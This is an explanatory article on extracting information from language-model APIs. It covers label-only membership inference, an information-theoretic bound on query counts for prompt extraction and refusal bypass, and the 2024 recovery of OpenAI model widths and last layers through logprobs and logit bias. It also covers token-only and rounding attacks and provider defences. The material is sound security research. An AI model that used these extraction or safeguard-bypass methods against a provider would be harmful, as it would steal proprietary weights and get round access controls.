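MemGuard reduced the older attack to 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, but an attacker who ignored the scores and used the gap attack would still have been right 67.1% of the time on the shopping records. The older attack had been tuned on undefended models and relied on a pattern in the scores that MemGuard removed. MemGuard leaves every label unchanged, so it can't stop an attack that uses only labels. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend the gap attack as a check on such defences. If a score-based attack does worse than the gap attack, it hasn't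 been properly adapted to the defence, and its poor result isn't evidence of privacy.

The defences that held up changed how the model was trained. Strong regularization and differential privacy both worked. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the model. Both defences reduced accuracy considerably, but starting from a model trained on other data recovered much of the loss. Better accuracy on new data didn't guarantee privacy. Training on shifted copies of each image raised one model's accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7%, but also helped an attacker who queried the model with shifted copies.

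Most of these targets were small, overfitted models, and the attackers knew the architecture and had similar data. Average accuracy can also overstate an attack's usefulness, because an attacker trying to expose a particular person needs few false positives. *OSLO* (2024) notes that label-only attacks usually need many queries and find few members when the false positive rate must be low.

Hiding scores has worked better for large language models, at least against older attacks. In one set of 16 tests in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025), an attack based on the probability the model assigns to a text scored between 0.58 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Three attacks that used only generated text scored between 0.50 and 0.55 in 12 of the tests and at most 0.73 in the other four.

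Newer methods try to estimate the missing probabilities. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) describes one called PETAL, which estimates a token's probability from how close the model's output is to it in meaning, since the two are correlated. A text that the model nearly reproduces therefore gets a high estimated probability, and the attacker compares the resulting score with a threshold. In-Context Probing uses a similar substitute on fine-tuned models. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* itself moves from single passages to entities, which it describes as closer to real disputes about privacy and copyright.

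### Bits leaked per query

The attacks so far make up for a missing score with repeated queries. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, proposed a general formula for that trade and tested it on language models. They write $Z$ for everything the API reveals in response to one query, which may include text, token probabilities and a reasoning trace. $T$ is what the attacker is trying to determine. It can be a yes-or-no flag for whether an attack succeeds, or a longer secret such as a hidden system prompt. The mutual information between them,

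$$I(Z;T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(z,t)}{p(z)\,p(t)}\right]$$

is the average number of bits that one response reveals about $T$. If the response is unrelated to $T$, the fraction is always 1 and the information is zero. For an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, a perfectly reliable answer carries one bit, while an answer that is right 56% of the time carries about 0.01 bit.

For an attacker who will accept a probability of error $\varepsilon$, they give the minimum number of queries as

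$$N_{\min}(\varepsilon) = \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the numerator is $\log_2 100$, or 6.64:

| Leak per query | Queries |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | 6.6 |
| 0.1 bit | 66 |
| 0.01 bit | 664 |

Halving the leak doubles the number of queries. Reducing the error from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand also just doubles it, because the number of queries is proportional to the logarithm of one over the error.

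The formula is more reliable as a scaling rule than as a strict minimum. A perfectly reliable one-bit answer settles a yes-or-no question in one query, but the formula gives a minimum of 6.6. Its figure for weak signals is also too high in simple cases. If each answer is independently right 56% of the time, an attacker can keep asking until one answer has come up 20 more times than the other. This takes about 160 queries on average, compared with 664 in the table, and gives the wrong result less than 1% of the time. The number of queries needed still doubles when the leak halves, so the formula is better for comparing two API designs than for setting a safe rate limit.

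The proof assumes that $T$ is a fixed secret and that the randomness in each response is independent of earlier responses. These assumptions fit recovering a hidden prompt better than a jailbreak, where the attacker keeps changing the request and each new version may succeed or fail.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacks tried to extract system prompts, get past refusals or recover text that the researchers had made a model forget. Attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries. Adding token probabilities reduced this to about a hundred, and adding the full reasoning trace reduced it to a few dozen. Probabilities or a trace added roughly half a bit per query. If the scaling rule holds, a tenfold to hundredfold reduction in queries from that half bit means that the answer alone leaked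 only about 0.005 to 0.06 bit per query.

The savings depended on the attacker using the extra information. When attacks adapted each query to earlier responses, a log-log plot of queries against leakage had a slope between −0.97 and −1.03 for every model, close to the predicted −1. When attacks ignored the extra output and rephrased the same request until something worked, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, so the extra output made little difference.

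These results support the ordering of the three signals better than the exact query counts. Kaneko and Baldwin stopped each attack after 2,000 queries and estimated the leakage with another neural network. They also got several models to produce their "thinking" by asking them to reason step by step, and that text may differ from the trace of a model trained to reason before answering. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, acknowledges that the leakage estimates are approximate and that response times or caching could reveal information the study didn't count.

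Making replies less random also reduced the leak. Attacks needed more queries when Kaneko and Baldwin lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, or top-p from 0.95 to 0.5. They suggest that a provider could therefore offset the risk of showing probabilities or reasoning by making replies less random and rate limits stricter. However, rate limits apply per account, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues warn that attackers can spread their queries over many accounts.

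## OpenAI and Google in 2024: recovering a model's last layer from log-probabilities and logit bias

In March 2024, Carlini and colleagues published the first attack known to recover part of a commercial language model's weights. They copied the last layer of OpenAI's ada model for $4 and of the larger babbage model for $12. Three days later, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, described nearly the same method, developed independently. Both groups used ordinary API calls that combined top-five logprobs with logit bias. OpenAI offered both features, as did Google for its PaLM-2 model.

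The attack uses the matrix multiplication that turns the hidden state into logits:

$$z = W \cdot g(p)$$

The matrix $W$ has $l$ rows and $h$ columns, where $l$ is the size of the vocabulary and $h$ is the length of the hidden state, also called the model's width. The attack works only because $h$ is far smaller than $l$. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have widths of 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

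### Why the logits reveal the width

Take a model with four tokens and a width of two. Three prompts, A, B and C, produce the hidden states (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1). Multiplying each state by the rows of $W$ gives these logits:

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| "blue" | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| "green" | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
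| "grey" | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |

The attacker sees only the last three columns. Each contains four numbers, but column C is twice column A minus column B. Any later prompt will also give a weighted sum of A and B, because every pair of numbers is a weighted sum of (2, 1) and (1, 3), and multiplying by $W$ keeps the weights the same. All the logits this model can produce therefore lie on a plane inside a four-dimensional space. In a model with a width of 4,096, the 4,097th column would be a weighted sum of the earlier ones, however large the vocabulary.

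The width is the number of columns that aren't mixtures of others. Counting them directly fails on a real API because rounding keeps any column from being an exact mixture. Carlini and colleagues instead used singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that finds perpendicular directions in which the columns extend and gives a size, called a singular value, for each. The singular values of this table are 6.71, 5.48 and 0. Two are nonzero, so the width is two. If the API returned 4.01 instead of 4 for the last entry, the third value would rise to about 0.002, still more than 2,000 times smaller than the second. The attacker looks for the largest proportional drop from one singular value to the next.

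The attacker needs more prompts than the model's width, $h$, because the number of singular values can't exceed the number of prompts. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of large singular values grew with the number of prompts and leveled off at 2,048.

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models and came within one of the correct width on five. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768. That model's hidden states extended in only 757 directions at low precision, and the missing directions appeared at 64-bit precision with much smaller singular values than the rest. The method therefore measures the width a model uses, which can be slightly less than the width its designers chose. Storing the weights of a LLaMA model in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 did not change the result.

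### The layer, up to a change of coordinates

The same calculation also yields the layer. If $Q$ is the matrix of collected logits, singular value decomposition splits it into three factors, $Q = U \Sigma V^{\top}$. Keeping only the $h$ large singular values, $U\Sigma$ has the same shape as $W$, and its columns span the same space. It follows that

$$U\Sigma = W \cdot G$$

for some $h \times h$ matrix $G$ that the attacker doesn't know.

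In the 2016 attack on logistic regression, the attacker chose the numbers that the weights multiplied, and could solve for the weights. Here the attacker sees only the product of two unknowns, $W$ and $g(p)$. Suppose the owner of the four-token model doubled the first column of $W$ and halved the first number in every hidden state. The row for "green" would become (2, 1), prompt A's hidden state would become (1, 1), and the logit would still be 3. In general,

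$$W \cdot g(p) = (W G)\,(G^{-1} g(p))$$

so the logits can't distinguish $W$ from $WG$. For a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, $W$ has 410 million entries and $G$ has 16.8 million. The attack leaves about 4% as many unknowns as the layer has numbers.

To check a copy, Carlini and colleagues found the $G$ that best aligned it with the real weights and measured the remaining difference. On the open models, the typical error in a weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialized matrix. An attacker without the real weights can't carry out this alignment.

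Errors in the logits affect the recovered width and the recovered layer differently. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) added random noise to the logits of a toy model with a width of 64. Even when the noise was as large as the logits, the largest drop in the singular values still came after the 64th, which gave the correct width. The error in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the noise.

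An attacker can narrow down $G$ further. Most language models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer, so all hidden states lie on a sphere. Multiplying by $W$ stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. Fitting that ellipsoid to the logits determines $W$ up to a rotation. Carlini and colleagues did this for a model with 14 million parameters.

Recovering the ellipsoid takes far more money and time for larger models. An ellipsoid in $h$ dimensions has $h(h+3)/2$ unknown coefficients, and each answer supplies one equation. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) calculates that, at OpenAI's September 2025 prices, collecting enough answers would cost about $1,000 for the small model babbage-002 and over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. The fitting time grows with the sixth power of $h$, so doubling $h$ makes the calculation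 64 times as long. The paper's rough extrapolation for a typical 70-billion-parameter model is thousands of years.

Carlini and colleagues proved that more queries can't determine the remaining rotation, because an owner could rotate every hidden state and adjust all the other layers to match without changing any output. Their proof assumes that weights can take any value, but companies often store them rounded to 4 or 8 bits. In that case, only one of the candidate matrices should consist entirely of permitted values. Finding that matrix is computationally hard in general, and they left open whether it would be hard for real models.

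### From five logprobs to all the logits

The calculations above need complete columns of logits, but OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only five tokens. Logit bias supplied the rest.

Let $R$ be the token that the model ranks first when there is no bias. The attacker adds a large bias $B$ to another token $i$, which brings it into the top five. The API then returns these two logprobs:

$$y_R = z_R - \log S, \qquad y_i = z_i + B - \log S$$

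Here $S$ is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits after the bias. The attacker doesn't know $S$, but it is the same in both equations, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

Suppose three tokens have logits 2, 0 and −1, and the attacker adds a bias of 5 to the third. The logits become 2, 0 and 4, and their exponentials sum to 62.99, whose logarithm is 4.143. The API returns log-probabilities of −2.143 for the first token and −0.143 for the third. The formula gives −2.143 + 0.143 + 5 = 3, which is the true gap between 2 and −1. Carlini and colleagues print the formula with $B$ subtracted, which would give −7 here. Finlayson and colleagues add the bias in their equivalent formula, as above.

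One query can measure four tokens this way. If the attacker biases four tokens, $R$ still outranks every other unbiased token, so it ranks fifth at worst and stays in the returned list. OpenAI let users bias up to 300 tokens per request, so the limit came from the number of logprobs returned.

The measured logits are all relative to $R$, and different prompts may have different top tokens. Finlayson and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting each column's average from its entries. Adding a constant to a column doesn't change the result, so centred logprobs and centred logits are identical.

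The layer needs about as many complete columns as the width. For a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, at four logits per query, that takes

$$4{,}096 \times \frac{100{,}000}{4} \approx 102 \text{ million queries}$$

Finding only the width is much cheaper, because the attacker can ignore most of the vocabulary. A selection of slightly more than $h$ tokens has the same number of large singular values as the complete set, except in unlikely cases. This reduces the count to roughly

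$$4{,}096 \times \frac{4{,}096}{4} \approx 4.2 \text{ million queries}$$

Carlini and colleagues also reduced the number of tokens they paid for. Each query needs at least one input token and one output token, and gpt-3.5-turbo added about seven more. At four logits per query, that is 2.25 tokens per logit. They gave a fifth token an even larger bias, so that the model kept repeating it, and read the four other logprobs at every position. Each repetition lengthens the text before the next token, so the longer text acts as a new prompt and supplies part of a new column. With ten repetitions, the attack needs only 0.45 tokens per logit.

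The attack works poorly if all five places go to new tokens, even though this looks more efficient. Without $R$ in the list, the attacker has to rely on the probability left over for all the other tokens, which a large bias pushes towards zero. In the three-token example, a bias of 20 on the third token leaves about 0.00000005 for the other two, so a tiny rounding error ruins the calculation. In tests, the method with a reference token recovered logits to 23 binary digits, compared with 11.5 for the method without one. The method without one also needed 0.64 queries per logit instead of 0.25, because some queries had to be repeated.

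Even an API that returned a single logprob and allowed only a bias of −1 would leak the logits. Lowering one token's logit makes the top token slightly more likely, and the size of the increase depends on how likely the lowered token was:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{\,y_{\text{top}} - y'_{\text{top}}} - 1}{e^{-1} - 1}$$

In this formula, $y_{\text{top}}$ is the top token's logprob before the change and $y'_{\text{top}}$ is its logprob afterwards. With logits of 2, 0 and −1, a bias of −1 on the third token raises the top logprob from −0.170 to −0.143. The formula then gives the third token a probability of 0.042, which is correct. This method takes one query per logit but recovers only about six bits of each.

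### What the attack recovered and what it cost

Carlini and colleagues had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realized that it would work on the APIs of commercial models. They built a proof of concept in November and notified the affected companies in December. Before attacking any of OpenAI's models, they obtained its permission, and they chose these five because no other production models came with permission in advance:

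| Model | Width | Cost of the width | Cost of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. For ada and babbage, the recovered layers matched the real ones with typical errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007 after alignment. Carlini and colleagues write at one point that the layer attack worked on all five models, but they mark it in their results as not run on the last three, to protect the weights. The evidence that a complete layer can be recovered from a commercial model therefore comes from two small, old models. The same mathematics applies to larger models, and the exact widths show that the logits of gpt-3.5-turbo were accurate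 enough for at least the first stage, which finds the width.

The researchers published the widths of the three smaller models because OpenAI had retired those models. OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths of the gpt-3.5-turbo models, and they deleted all the data from the attack. They later found a way to tell whether a model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm, two common normalization methods. LayerNorm removes one dimension from the centred hidden states, so one singular value drops. They detected LayerNorm in ada and babbage but could not test gpt-3.5-turbo because they had deleted the data.

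Carlini and colleagues included PaLM-2 among the vulnerable models, but none of the reported extractions involved a Google model. Anthropic's models weren't vulnerable, because its API didn't offer logit bias. Google changed its API after the 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, shortly before the attack became public.

### A second estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues queried another version of gpt-3.5-turbo between 1 and 19 February 2024, before OpenAI's change. The API could return one of several slightly different sets of scores for the same request, perhaps because copies of the model were running on different hardware. Combining logprobs from different sets would have corrupted the columns.

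They identified each set by the gap between the logprobs of the model's two most likely tokens, which doesn't change when other tokens are biased. But keeping both tokens in the list leaves only three places for new ones. With four sets of scores in use, they estimated that a complete column would take an average of 133,000 calls, compared with 25,000 for a consistent API. For a model with a width of 4,096, that would raise the cost of recovering the layer from $512 to $2,724.

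They collected nearly 6,000 answers, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Designers usually choose a power of two for the width, so they guessed that the true width was 4,096 and that corrupted answers had inflated the count. About 500 corrupted answers would account for the difference. They said such an estimate would cost less than $1,000.

This guess rests on a design convention as well as the data. Carlini and colleagues knew the correct width of two other versions but had agreed not to publish it, so their work can't be used to check the guess.

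Ellis, Wang and colleagues later estimated model widths with less access in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). They used one logprob at a time, without logit bias, and their average error on 32 open models was 23%.

### How much one layer is worth

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size from its technical report, citing competition and safety. A model's width is a clue to its size, because models of similar width tend to have similar numbers of parameters. Most known models with a width of 4,096 have around seven billion parameters, so Finlayson and colleagues thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about that many for each token. They warned that the total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. A competitor could use the width to estimate roughly what the model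 costs to run, but would learn nothing about its training data or methods.

With the recovered layer, an attacker can measure some of the logits for a new prompt and calculate the rest. Suppose the attacker already has columns A and B of the four-token model and measures only two logits for a new prompt, 3 for "red" and −1 for "blue". The only mixture of A and B that fits is twice A minus B, so the logits for "green" and "grey" must be 2 and 4. For a model with a width of 4,096, the attacker measures 4,096 logits instead of 100,000. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this cuts the number of calls per complete answer from at least 20,000 to about 800, which helps anyone who needs complete logits for distillation or for reconstructing hidden prompts. Finlayson and colleagues also proposed using the layer to audit providers, since any change to it means the provider has changed the model.

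Some of the layer's properties don't depend on $G$. In the four-token model, the row for "red" lies halfway between the rows for "green" and "grey". Its logit is always the average of theirs, so it can never be the highest, and greedy decoding will never produce "red", whatever the prompt. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could find such tokens in a commercial model from the recovered layer alone and use them to provoke unexpected behaviour.

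The last layer can't generate text by itself, because it multiplies a hidden state that all the layers below are needed to compute. In a seven-billion-parameter model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, it would hold about 6% of the parameters. The attacker can calculate the hidden state for each prompt sent to the API, up to the unknown $G$, but each new prompt requires new queries.

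Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the layer, and they asked whether attacks like theirs threatened developers more than distillation already did. Finlayson and colleagues thought the method's benefits outweighed its harms and saw no need for providers to change their APIs. Distillation is more useful to a competitor who wants the model's abilities, because it produces a working model and doesn't require access to scores. The 2024 attack mattered mostly as a precedent, since researchers including Carlini and colleagues had until then dismissed precise extraction of production models as impractical.

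### Why the method stops at one layer

The attack depends on the last layer being linear, so that a mixture of hidden states gives the same mixture of logits. The layers below contain nonlinear functions, which don't preserve mixtures. Carlini and colleagues think even one such function would break the attack.

Khilar shows how the calculation fails on a toy model with a width of 64. Its inputs varied in only eight directions, but they passed through a nonlinear block with 32 hidden units before reaching the last layer. The block bent the eight-dimensional set of inputs so that it extended in 40 directions, much as a circle is a one-dimensional curve that extends in two. The singular values looked like those of a linear layer of width 40 and didn't reveal the block beneath it. Khilar then measured small neighbourhoods of the hidden states and found that they had seven or eight dimensions.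 An attacker could use this difference to detect a narrow nonlinear block, but not to recover its weights.

Khilar's inputs used only eight of the 64 available directions, so 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in the block's first matrix could change without altering any answer. That proportion depends on the choice of eight directions, and a commercial model's inputs would probably use far more of its weights. The weights that don't affect the answers prevent an attacker from recovering the original block exactly, but they don't rule out building an equivalent one, because a copy with different values for them would behave identically.

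Attackers have built equivalents when they could choose the numbers entering a block. Zheng and colleagues did this for a single block. They also describe an attack from November 2026 that extends to small transformers with several layers. It rescales the numerical inputs to separate the layers, uses the complete output vector at every position, and computes in 128-bit arithmetic. Hasan and Vassilev also needed direct access to part of a network. They suggest that an attacker might get it where a company splits a model into modules that others can call separately.

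The last-layer attack gives the attacker the final hidden state up to $G$, which is part of what these methods need. They also need the attacker to choose the numbers entering a block, which a text API still prevents.

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) extends the search for linear structure from the next token's logits to those of whole sequences, without separating the model's layers. Its method uses only the outputs, so it doesn't depend on a particular architecture. It describes how a model continues a text but doesn't recover the model's weights.

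## How providers restricted log-probabilities and logit bias, and what the limits stop

OpenAI had limited logprobs once before the 2024 attack. Its API had an option called echo, which returned the user's prompt along with the reply. Combined with logprobs, echo gave the model's scores at every position in the prompt, so one query with a 100-token prompt returned scores for about 100 different contexts. Carlini and colleagues write that OpenAI stopped accepting the two options together in 2023, although each still worked alone. They cite this as a precedent for one of their own proposals but don't give OpenAI's reason. The change made their attack harder because they could no longer read scores throughout a long prompt and had to make the model repeat a token many times to get similar data.

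### The changes after the 2024 attack

The reason for the next restrictions is clearer, because Carlini and colleagues write that OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response to the attack. Nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so they were well placed to know. They say both companies' measures prevent the attack or make it more expensive, but they give no other details of Google's change.

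In March 2024, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the logprobs its API returned. In the earlier example, the tokens "yes", "no" and "maybe" have logprobs of −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, and a bias of +3 on "maybe" makes it the most likely token. Before the change, the API would have returned the new logprob for "maybe", −0.41, and an attacker could have calculated the original from it. After the change, the bias still made the model write "maybe", but the API returned the three original logprobs.

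Developers worked this out on OpenAI's forum. In the thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer reported that code using a large bias to get logprobs for a chosen set of answers had stopped working. The developer first suspected a software version, then dated the change to 3 March. According to another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, by 4 March the API also returned up to 20 logprobs instead of five, so each query returned more scores, but always the same ones for a given prompt. One user there linked the change to a paper on extracting training data, and another objected that the paper was already three months old. A reply in *Logit_bias not working as expected* gives the same explanation as Carlini and colleagues, though it isn't a statement from OpenAI. *llm api probs*, a web article on recovering complete logprobs through logit bias, now opens with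 a notice that its methods no longer apply to OpenAI.

### What an attacker pays at each level

The change stopped the attacks that read logprobs, but a user could still set a bias and see which token won. Carlini and colleagues had measured what it costs to recover logits at several levels of access. The last column applies their figures to the roughly 16.8 million logits needed to find the width of a model that is 4,096 wide:

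| What the API returns | Method | Queries per logit | Bits of precision | Queries to find the width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | Compare four tokens with a reference token | 0.25 | 23.0 | 4.2 million |
| Top logprob only | Lower one token, watch the top one | 1.0 | 6.1 | 16.8 million |
| Chosen token only | Search one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 | 168 million |
| Chosen token only | Search many tokens at once | 5.4 | 15.7 | 91 million |
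| Chosen token only | The same, with better-chosen biases | 3.7 | 18.0 | 62 million |

An attacker needs 0.011 queries per bit with five logprobs, 0.16 with one and 0.21 with none. The largest increase comes from cutting five logprobs to one, so a provider that does this and restricts logit bias gets most of the protection it would get from removing logprobs altogether.

Carlini and colleagues used the top-five method for all their runs on OpenAI's models. Their released code for the token-only methods tests those methods without calling an API, so there is no comparable demonstration of them on a commercial model.

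### Reading a token through the top logprob

If an API returns one logprob but lets users set any bias, the attacker can push each token to the top and read it there. With a bias of $B$ and a returned probability of $P'$, the token's original probability is

$$P = \frac{1}{e^{B}/P' - e^{B} + 1}$$

In the three-token example, a bias of 3 gives "maybe" a probability of 0.665. The formula then gives 1/(30.19 − 20.09 + 1), or 0.090, which is correct.

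If the API allows only a bias of −1, the attacker has to fall back on lowering a token and watching the top logprob. That bias removes 63.2% of the token's share of the softmax sum, so for a token with a probability of 0.01, the top logprob rises by

$$-\log\left(1 - 0.632 \times 0.01\right) = 0.0063$$

The method loses precision because the shift in the top logprob is so small. A token with a probability of one in ten thousand moves it by only 0.00006, which would mostly disappear if the API rounded to four decimals. Most tokens in a vocabulary are even less likely. A stronger negative bias wouldn't help much, since even banning a token with a probability of 0.01 would raise the top logprob by only 0.01005.

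### Searching with the chosen token alone

Even without logprobs, the attacker can find each gap by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. If that range is initially 0 to 100, ten queries narrow it to a width of about 0.1.

An attacker can learn more from each reply by biasing many tokens at once. Suppose the attacker adds 1.5 to the logit of "no" and 1.8 to that of "maybe", and the model answers "no". The original logit of "no" is then at most 1.5 below that of "yes" and at least 0.3 above that of "maybe". With 300 biased tokens, one reply gives 300 such limits. The attacker can also combine them. If A is at most 2 above B, and B is at most 1 above C, then A is at most 3 above C. Carlini and colleagues treat these limits as distances between tokens and compute the shortest path between two tokens to find the tightest limit on their gap.

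The first version of the attack set each token's bias as if its logit lay in the middle of the range of values still possible for it. Tokens with wide ranges then had the highest biased logit too often, and the attacker learned little about the others. The improved version makes every token about equally likely to have the highest biased logit. With 300 tokens, it sets the biases as if each logit lay about 98% of the way up its range. This reduced the number of queries per logit from 5.4 to 3.7 and also improved the precision.

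The number of queries needed per logit can't fall much further. A query that reveals which of 300 tokens ranks highest gives at most about eight bits of information. Carlini and colleagues calculate a lower limit of $0.81 + 0.12\,b$ queries per logit for $b$ bits of precision, or about three queries for 18 bits. Their proof assumes that logits are independent and evenly spread over their range. Real logits cluster, so an attacker who knew their usual distribution might need somewhat fewer queries. Mitka's (2024) bachelor's thesis at the University of Twente also derives lower limits and describes a new token-only algorithm.

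By the same reasoning, a provider could increase the number of queries needed by letting users bias fewer tokens at a time. With one biased token, each reply gives only a yes-or-no answer, so finding a logit to 18 bits of precision would take about 25 queries. In their work on rounding, Chen and Gong searched this way to slightly higher precision and used about 27 queries per logit.

### What rounding gives away

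These searches reveal the differences between logits, and Chen and Gong's rounding method recovers the constant shared by all the logits. The attacker chooses biases that raise two logits to a power of two, where the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers doubles, then slightly increases one bias. The attacker uses the biases at which the behaviour changes to work out how far the original logit was from that power of two.

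Their limit of 52 queries consists of:

- two to choose a pair of tokens, by asking for the top token and then suppressing it to see another;
- at most 23 to find the gap between their logits;
- three to find which token the server prefers in a tie;
- at most three to find the logit's place in a rounding pattern that repeats every four steps;
- at most 21 to find the logit itself.

A deterministic method that always recovers both logits and the tie-breaking order needs at least 46 queries in the worst case, not counting any used to choose the pair of tokens. If the logits have only 16-bit precision, fewer queries are needed because there are fewer values to distinguish. For one common 16-bit format, an attacker who knows the precision needs at most 15 queries after choosing the pair.

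The proof requires greedy decoding, stable scores and a known range for the logits. It also requires the server to convert each bias separately, add it with a single correctly rounded operation, and break ties the same way every time. Chen and Gong tested the range condition on 11 open models with 14 million to 4 billion parameters. The logits lay inside the assumed range on 504 of 704 inputs, and on those the method recovered every pair exactly. On the other 200, it gave a wrong answer 103 times and no answer 97 times.

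An attacker who doesn't know the range can try several, but this takes more calls. Chen and Gong did this in tests on the small Qwen model, which they ran in the serving programs vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. They used about 119 calls per input on average. A broader search on another model took about 2,400.

Logits that change between requests may be a bigger obstacle on a commercial service than occasional wrong replies. When Chen and Gong changed the number of inputs processed together, the logits shifted slightly, and 15 of 16 recovered pairs came out different. A service that groups requests from many customers could therefore change the values an attacker is trying to recover during the attack. Wrong replies are easier to handle if the logits stay fixed. With 10% of replies flipped at random, asking each question once recovered only 17 of 2,520 cases, but repeating each question until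 the evidence was strong recovered 2,502, with about 243 responses per case. The researchers ran all the servers themselves and didn't test a commercial API.

Gaps between logits determine the last layer only after its average row is subtracted from every row. The constant makes it possible to recover that average too. Chen and Gong did this and copied the complete last layer of a 260,000-parameter model, up to the usual unknown change of coordinates. They used 96 inputs and about 1.4 million token choices, only about 2% of which went towards finding the constants.

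OpenAI's 2024 change wouldn't prevent this kind of leak, because bias still affects which token is chosen. Chen and Gong propose subtracting the largest logit from all of them before adding any bias, so that two sets of logits differing only by a constant become identical. In their test, this removed all 2,578 differences that an attacker could have used, while subtracting it after adding the bias removed none. The fix changed no token choices under 9,216 random biases, but it changed 369 of 3,168 choices when the biases made two tokens almost exactly tied. The fix doesn't hide the gaps between logits, so the token-only search still works.

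### The other defences

Removing logit bias stops all these methods, since each one works by changing a token's logit and measuring the effect. It also removes a control that developers use to steer and constrain text. Some weaker attacks would still work, such as the width estimates by Ellis and colleagues, which needed no logit bias. Carlini and colleagues warn that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings might also leak logits over many queries.

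A block-list would let users ban tokens without promoting or weighting them. Carlini and colleagues write that this would prevent their attack while keeping some of the uses of logit bias. If the API returns logprobs, it has to calculate them before applying the ban for this defence to work. Otherwise, banning "maybe" in the three-token example raises the probability of "yes" from 0.665 to 0.731, and the attacker can calculate the probability of "maybe" from two queries, as 1 − 0.665/0.731 = 0.09. If the API returns no logprobs, the attacker can still ban the top token to see which one comes next, which reveals the order of the tokens but not the gaps between them.

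Carlini and colleagues also suggest refusing any request that combines logit bias with logprobs. They say their attack is ten times more efficient when it can use both, though the query counts in their comparison give a factor of about 15. OpenAI's version is easier on users, who can still send both in one request. It needn't give attackers extra information, because they could get the same information by sending the bias in one request and asking for logprobs in another. But the API must also hide the logprob of an unlikely token that a bias has forced into the reply. Otherwise an attacker could force each token in turn and read its original logprob.

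Adding noise to the logits makes the recovered layer less accurate, but it also makes the returned scores less useful. The noise must be the same whenever a prompt is repeated, because an attacker can reduce random noise to a tenth by averaging 100 repetitions. Carlini and colleagues tested consistent noise on GPT-2, ada and babbage, and the error in the recovered layer grew with the noise. They call these tests preliminary and don't recommend a noise level. The model's width is harder to hide, since Khilar could still recover it from a toy model when the noise was as large as the logits.

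A provider can limit how many queries with logit bias a user makes on each prompt. To find that a model's width is 4,096, an attacker needs more than 4,096 logits from each prompt, which takes more than 1,024 queries at four logits per query. If the API returns only the chosen token, getting those logits takes about 15,000 queries. A cap of a few hundred would stop both attacks and would probably inconvenience few customers, who have little reason to try thousands of biases on one prompt. However, a cap set just below the model's width would reveal the width. The provider would also have to store each user's queries, and pool them across users to catch an attacker with several accounts, which creates a privacy risk.

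Detection relies on the same pattern of repeated prompts with changing biases and doesn't require a fixed limit. But researchers have often evaded earlier detectors of this kind, and Carlini and colleagues don't test one against their own attack.

A provider can disguise a model's width without changing the API. It adds extra columns to the last layer and feeds them random numbers, keeping their effect small enough that the model's predictions hardly change. Carlini and colleagues did this to GPT-2 Small, which is 768 wide, and then measured a width of 1,024 with their own method. This misleads an attacker about the model's size, but it doesn't remove the original layer from the logits. Carlini and colleagues didn't test an attacker who expected the trick. If the random numbers changed with every query, such an attacker could average them out.

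They also describe a change to the model that would defeat the linear argument altogether. The last layer would be split in two, with a nonlinear function between the parts and an intermediate width larger than the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000, the second part alone would hold more than ten billion weights, compared with 410 million in the original layer of a model that is 4,096 wide.

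All these limits protect only the endpoint that applies them, and other endpoints, such as those for fine-tuning, can return equivalent scores.

### Reasoning models and current limits

OpenAI's reasoning models reject more than the 2024 fix required. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI reasoning models*, which covers models from o1-preview (September 2024) to o3-pro (June 2025), lists logprobs and logit bias as unsupported, along with temperature and top-p. None of the methods above work through that API on models that reject both logprobs and logit bias. But Microsoft gives no reason for the restrictions, and the same list includes an old setting for maximum reply length that has nothing to do with extraction, so protection from extraction may be only a side effect.

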